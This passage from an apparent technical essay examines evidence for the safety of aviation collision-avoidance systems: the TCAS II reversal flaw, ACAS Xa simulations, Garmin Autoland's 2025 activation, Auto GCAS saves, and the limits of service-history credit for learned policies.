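| International, Lincoln Laboratory | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| International, European team | – | – | 11.0% | 7.0% |

When both crews comply, the flawed and corrected rules give the same results to one decimal place. A test programme in which pilots always complied would almost certainly have missed the flaw. But radar recordings around Boston showed that most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and a relatively high share moved in the wrong direction.

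The last two rows give reason for caution about all such figures. Two teams simulated nominally the same situation with the same version and the international model, but one team's risk ratio was almost four times the other's. Estimates of the improvement from the correction are more consistent than estimates of the absolute risk. In encounters built around the flaw, Lincoln Laboratory found 46% fewer near mid-air collisions overall, but only 24% fewer at the lowest altitudes, where advisories come 15 to 20 seconds before the aircraft are closest and leave little time to detect that a crew is not complying.

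The correction can also cause a collision that the old rules would have prevented. Zeitlin and colleagues calculated that the old rules are still about seven times as risky, unless crews follow around 99% of advisories.

Version 7.1 also corrected the wording of an advisory. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant to reduce vertical speed, but some pilots increased it. The new wording is "Level off, level off". RTCA approved the standard for version 7.1 in June 2008, eight years after the analysts identified the reversal problem. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that the software came into use in 2010.

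### Did readable rules make the error easy to find?

The case gives some support to the claim that they do. Analysts predicted the problem before either accident, although they may have found it by simulation rather than by reading. Once they understood it, they could identify the exact assumption and restriction responsible.

Many experts had read the TCAS version 7 rules before approving them, and Lincoln Laboratory had written programs specifically to study reversals between two TCAS-equipped aircraft (Chludzinski, 1999). The rules did what their designers intended, so a check for conflicts, gaps and loops would have found nothing wrong, and reading the rules could not have shown how often pilots would disobey them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) traces the reversal logic to assumptions and engineering judgement that operational experience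 later called into question.

Readable rules made the error in TCAS II easier to explain and repair, but did far less to show that it mattered. Reviewers checked the proposed correction by hand and found a few significant errors in it before it entered service. They also traced how the changed part connected to the rest of the logic, and confirmed that it could affect other functions only through the existing reversal logic. Engineers who retrain a neural network have no comparable way to confine a change.

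### How ACAS X differs

Dynamic programming optimises the ACAS X table's policy without trial-and-error training. Its designers apply their engineering judgement by setting the model and the costs instead of writing rules for each manoeuvre. Holland (2013) describes 15 months of repeated tuning to make the advisories acceptable to pilots and less disruptive to air traffic control. Each cost is easy to read, but changing one can alter the advice in many states, so engineers have to recalculate the table and repeat the simulations. In principle, the model can also include the probability that a pilot ignores an advisory. If that probability is wrong, the error will carry through to the table, and reviewers won't be able to find it by looking for a faulty rule.

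RTCA and EUROCAE have published a joint standard for ACAS Xa, the version intended to succeed TCAS II. To help EASA validate a revision of it, EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 in simulation. The encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours:

| Simulated measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II 7.1 |
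|---|---|
| Safety when pilots follow their advisories | 16% to 24% better |
| Safety when one pilot does not | About 47% better |
| Number of resolution advisories | About 60% fewer |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 85%, compared with 97% |
| Encounters with an unequipped aircraft and less than 5 seconds' warning before the advisory | 104, compared with 71 |

ACAS Xa also did slightly worse between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. In the very close encounters without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from these encounters. It recommended accepting ACAS Xa in Europe.

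Holland's earlier simulations showed a larger safety benefit for ACAS X, with 59% less collision risk than TCAS, as well as 59% fewer alerts. The two studies used different versions of ACAS X and different encounters, so the smaller safety benefit in the later study doesn't show that the system got worse. The reduction in alerts is the more dependable result because it was about the same in both studies. Simulations that also randomly vary sensor errors and pilot reactions often give higher near-collision probabilities than the conventional method, and the difference is larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II.

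The 30 billion simulated hours are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the encounter model comes from about 12 million hours of radar data. A kind of encounter absent from those data could still happen once in four million hours. At that rate, 30 billion real hours would contain 7,500 such encounters, while the simulation might contain none. EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in operation for this reason. There appear to be no published in-service figures for its collision risk or alert rate, so the comparison between the two generations still relies on simulation.

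### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Garmin Autoland is a conventional deterministic system that takes over in an emergency, chooses an airport and lands the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. More than 2,500 aircraft carry it, according to Garmin (2026). *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation since the first certification in May 2020.

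On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Garmin's Emergency Autoland system engaged automatically. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, landed and stopped on the runway.

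The pilots were conscious throughout, but the system automatically broadcast radio messages that wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation". It had responded correctly to the cabin pressure, but its message fit only the emergency its designers mainly had in mind. The operator says the pilots left the system on because of icing, mountains, cloud and the unexplained loss of pressure, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The operator also described the system's functions as all or nothing, which left the crew little room to share the work with it.

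One success is weak evidence of how reliably the system lands. At 95% confidence, a single successful trial rules out only a failure probability above 95%, so the case for the landing still depends on the testing before certification. The fleet's flight hours are better evidence about unwanted activations. If the fleet had flown a million hours with none, we could conclude with the same confidence that the rate was below about one in 333,000 hours. This assumes that someone would have recorded every unwanted activation, including any that a pilot cancelled within seconds.

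### Aircraft saved by Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, which pulls fighters out of dives, has a longer record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. The two pages were probably written at different times. In one case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an allied pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the aircraft rolled upright and recovered on its own.

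These individual cases are strong because an F-16 diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. The benefit could also be large, since Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, notes that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, but estimating its success rate requires counting the crashes it failed to prevent as well as its saves. Even twelve saves with no misses would be consistent with a failure probability of up to 22%, and it would take about 150 in a row to support the 98% figure from service alone. There also appears to be no public count of the system's nuisance activations.

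Aviation Week reports that the US Navy nonetheless plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Its record shows that run-time assurance can work in daily use with a simple monitor and a fixed recovery manoeuvre. But it has protected human pilots, who seldom fly towards the ground by mistake. A learned policy might need it far more often, and in situations that pilots never get into.

### Getting credit for flight hours

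Under DO-178C, an applicant can seek some credit for service history if the software and its use are similar enough and if problem reporting and change control have been reliable. Each condition would be hard to meet with a learned policy.

Accumulating hours is the easiest part of gathering evidence from service for a widely used system. The FAA counted about 25,000 TCAS units in 2011, according to Rosenkrans. If each flew 2,000 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate 50 million hours in a year, enough to test for a failure rate of one in 17 million hours. Testing for a rate of one in a billion requires three billion failure-free hours, which would take 60 years. A new policy on a few dozen drones would need far longer, and hours spent in empty airspace would provide almost no evidence about collision avoidance.

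Those hours count as failure-free only if people would have noticed any failures. At 4.7 events per million hours, Europe would have had about 59 cases of the TCAS reversal problem a year, or nearly 300 in five years, but people found only eight. Even at the bottom of the estimated range there would have been about 36. In most cases the aircraft probably passed each other without colliding, and nobody filed a report that identified the cause. Zeitlin and colleagues observe that such events were found wherever people were monitoring for them. For a learned policy, operators would need to record the states and actions in every encounter and look for narrow escapes, because waiting for collisions would reveal problems far too late.

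The software also has to stay the same. TCAS II went from version 6.0 to 7.1 in less than two decades, and each version changed the rules for issuing advisories or what the advisories say. Hours flown with version 7.0 are good evidence about how well 7.1 tracks other aircraft, as long as that part did not change, but weak evidence about the new reversal rules. Engineers can decide which hours still count by using the reviewers' analysis of what the correction could affect. An operator who retrained a learned policy could not keep credit for the old version's hours in the same way.
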